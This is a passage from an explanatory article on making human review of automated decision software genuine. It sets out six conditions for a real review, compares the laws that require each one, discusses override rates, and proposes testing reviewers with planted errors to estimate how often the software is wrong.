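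Reviewers may need to look beyond the data that the software used. Software might treat an enormous sum as a sign of fraud when somebody has only misplaced a comma, or a blank address as suspicious when the person has legal protection against disclosing it. A reviewer who is allowed to telephone can quickly clear up either problem, although the authority points out that requesting more information can itself burden the person.

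The draft also covers what reviewers see on screen. A red risk score suggests guilt before the reviewer has read anything, and whatever she sees first tends to anchor her judgement. The authority suggests having reviewers decide some cases before the software does and comparing the results. It also asks whether reviewers could decide without the software at all, since those who couldn't would struggle to notice when it is wrong.

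### Six conditions for a genuine review

These failures suggest a short test that checks six conditions separately, because any one can be missing while the other five are in place. Rosa's case shows what happens when each one is missing. The last column covers the laws in the first table.

| Condition | What goes wrong without it | Which laws require it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The reviewer learns about the broken scanner but can't stop the dismissal | GDPR (as regulators read it), UK rules, Platform Work Directive; SB 947 in effect, since the employer can't use an output the reviewer rejects |
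| Competence | She doesn't know that the ranking counts only scanned items | GDPR (as regulators read it), UK rules, Platform Work Directive; Medicare plans need a suitable clinician |
| Information | She sees the ranking and nothing else | GDPR (as regulators read it), UK rules, Medicare rules; SB 947, though the software's own data may be enough |
| Time | She has two minutes for each employee | None sets a minimum |
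| Freedom from penalty | She must justify every override to head office, but never an approval | Platform Work Directive |
| Records of overrides | Nobody can tell whether she has ever rejected a ranking | None expressly; the Platform Work Directive requires regular evaluations |

The laws regulate a reviewer's authority more strongly than the time she gets, although she can't use her authority without enough time. The Dutch regulator declines to set a number of minutes, since reviewing a dismissal takes longer than reviewing a disputed parking fee. But a regulator can check whether a workload is feasible without a fixed minimum. If software flags 300 employees a week and one reviewer works 35 hours, she has seven minutes for each. If reading a file and calling a supervisor takes half an hour, she can review only 70, and the other 230 don't get a full review.

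Rules that protect reviewers from penalties must still let an employer act against a reviewer who decides carelessly. The Dutch authority's draft tries to allow this while protecting people who make an honest mistake in overruling the software. It also warns that monitoring reviewers can make them less willing to disagree. SB 947 bars retaliation against employees who help to enforce it. A reviewer punished for rejecting a ranking might be able to rely on that, but the law doesn't expressly mention reviewers.

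Organisations need records because they may have to prove that their reviews were real, which Uber could not do. Useful records would cover the software's output, the reviewer's decision and reasons, the evidence the reviewer opened and how long the review took. SB 947 doesn't require these records, but its burden of proof gives California employers a good reason to keep them.

### Telling good software from a rubber stamp

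Once an organisation has records, it can start by calculating the override rate, which is how often people depart from the system's recommendations. An external audit of VioGén, the Spanish police's system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS accepts that this may reflect trust in the tool but thinks it raises questions about how independently the officers judged.

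Demanding more overrides would be a mistake. Green notes that some European guidance treats constant agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated, which could push organisations to produce disagreement for its own sake. Suppose software gets 10 decisions wrong in 1,000, and an office tells its staff to reject 50 to show that they are thinking. Even if they find all 10 errors, they will have to overturn 40 correct decisions.

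An override rate near zero is just as ambiguous. Suppose offices in Leeds and Hull each review 10,000 outputs and override 20, a rate of 0.2 per cent. Staff in Leeds caught all 20 of the software's mistakes, while staff in Hull caught 20 out of 500.

Planted errors could distinguish the Leeds office from the Hull office. If each office secretly added 50 wrong outputs to its queue, the staff in Leeds should catch nearly all of them, while the staff in Hull, who catch 4 per cent of errors, should catch about two.

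The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, suggests testing human reviewers with deliberately misleading data or outputs that they ought to reject, which it calls "mystery shopping". Airports already test baggage screeners in a similar way. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of luggage at unpredictable moments, then tells the screener whether she spotted them. This keeps screeners alert when real weapons are rare and measures how many of the inserted images they miss.

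The method can also help to estimate how often the software is wrong. As before, e is the software's error rate, and s and f are the shares of wrong and right decisions that reviewers overturn. The override rate r is then

r = s·e + f·(1−e)

An organisation that knows only r can't work out the other three. But planted errors measure s, and planted outputs that are known to be right measure f. Rearranging gives

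e = (r − f)/(s − f)

Suppose reviewers override 6.8 per cent of all real outputs, 60 per cent of the planted errors and 4 per cent of the planted correct outputs. The estimated error rate is (6.8 − 4) / (60 − 4), or 5 per cent.

The estimate is sensitive to f. With 400 planted correct outputs, f could easily be 2 or 6 per cent instead of 4, so the software's error rate could be anything from about 1.5 to 8 per cent. That range includes 6.25 per cent, the error rate above which reviewers with these rates reduce the total number of errors. An organisation would therefore need a much larger test to learn whether its reviewers were helping overall, though it could discover that they were approving everything with far fewer planted cases.

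The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Staff who notice a salary of $4 million for a warehouse packer may still miss a scan count that is a fifth too low. Staff must not be able to recognise the test cases, and someone has to remove them before any dismissal letters go out.

A related precaution in the Dutch draft is to add people the software did not flag to the reviewer's list. If everyone on the list is a suspect, the reviewer may start to assume that they are all guilty. Adding people at random gives her a reason to read each file and may turn up cases the software missed.

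Planted errors can test officers only where there is a right answer. Helen's bank could plant a refusal based on a debt that the applicant's papers show she has repaid, and an officer who confirmed it would clearly have failed. The bank couldn't test officers this way on Helen's year of unpaid leave, because two careful officers might disagree about how much that year should count.
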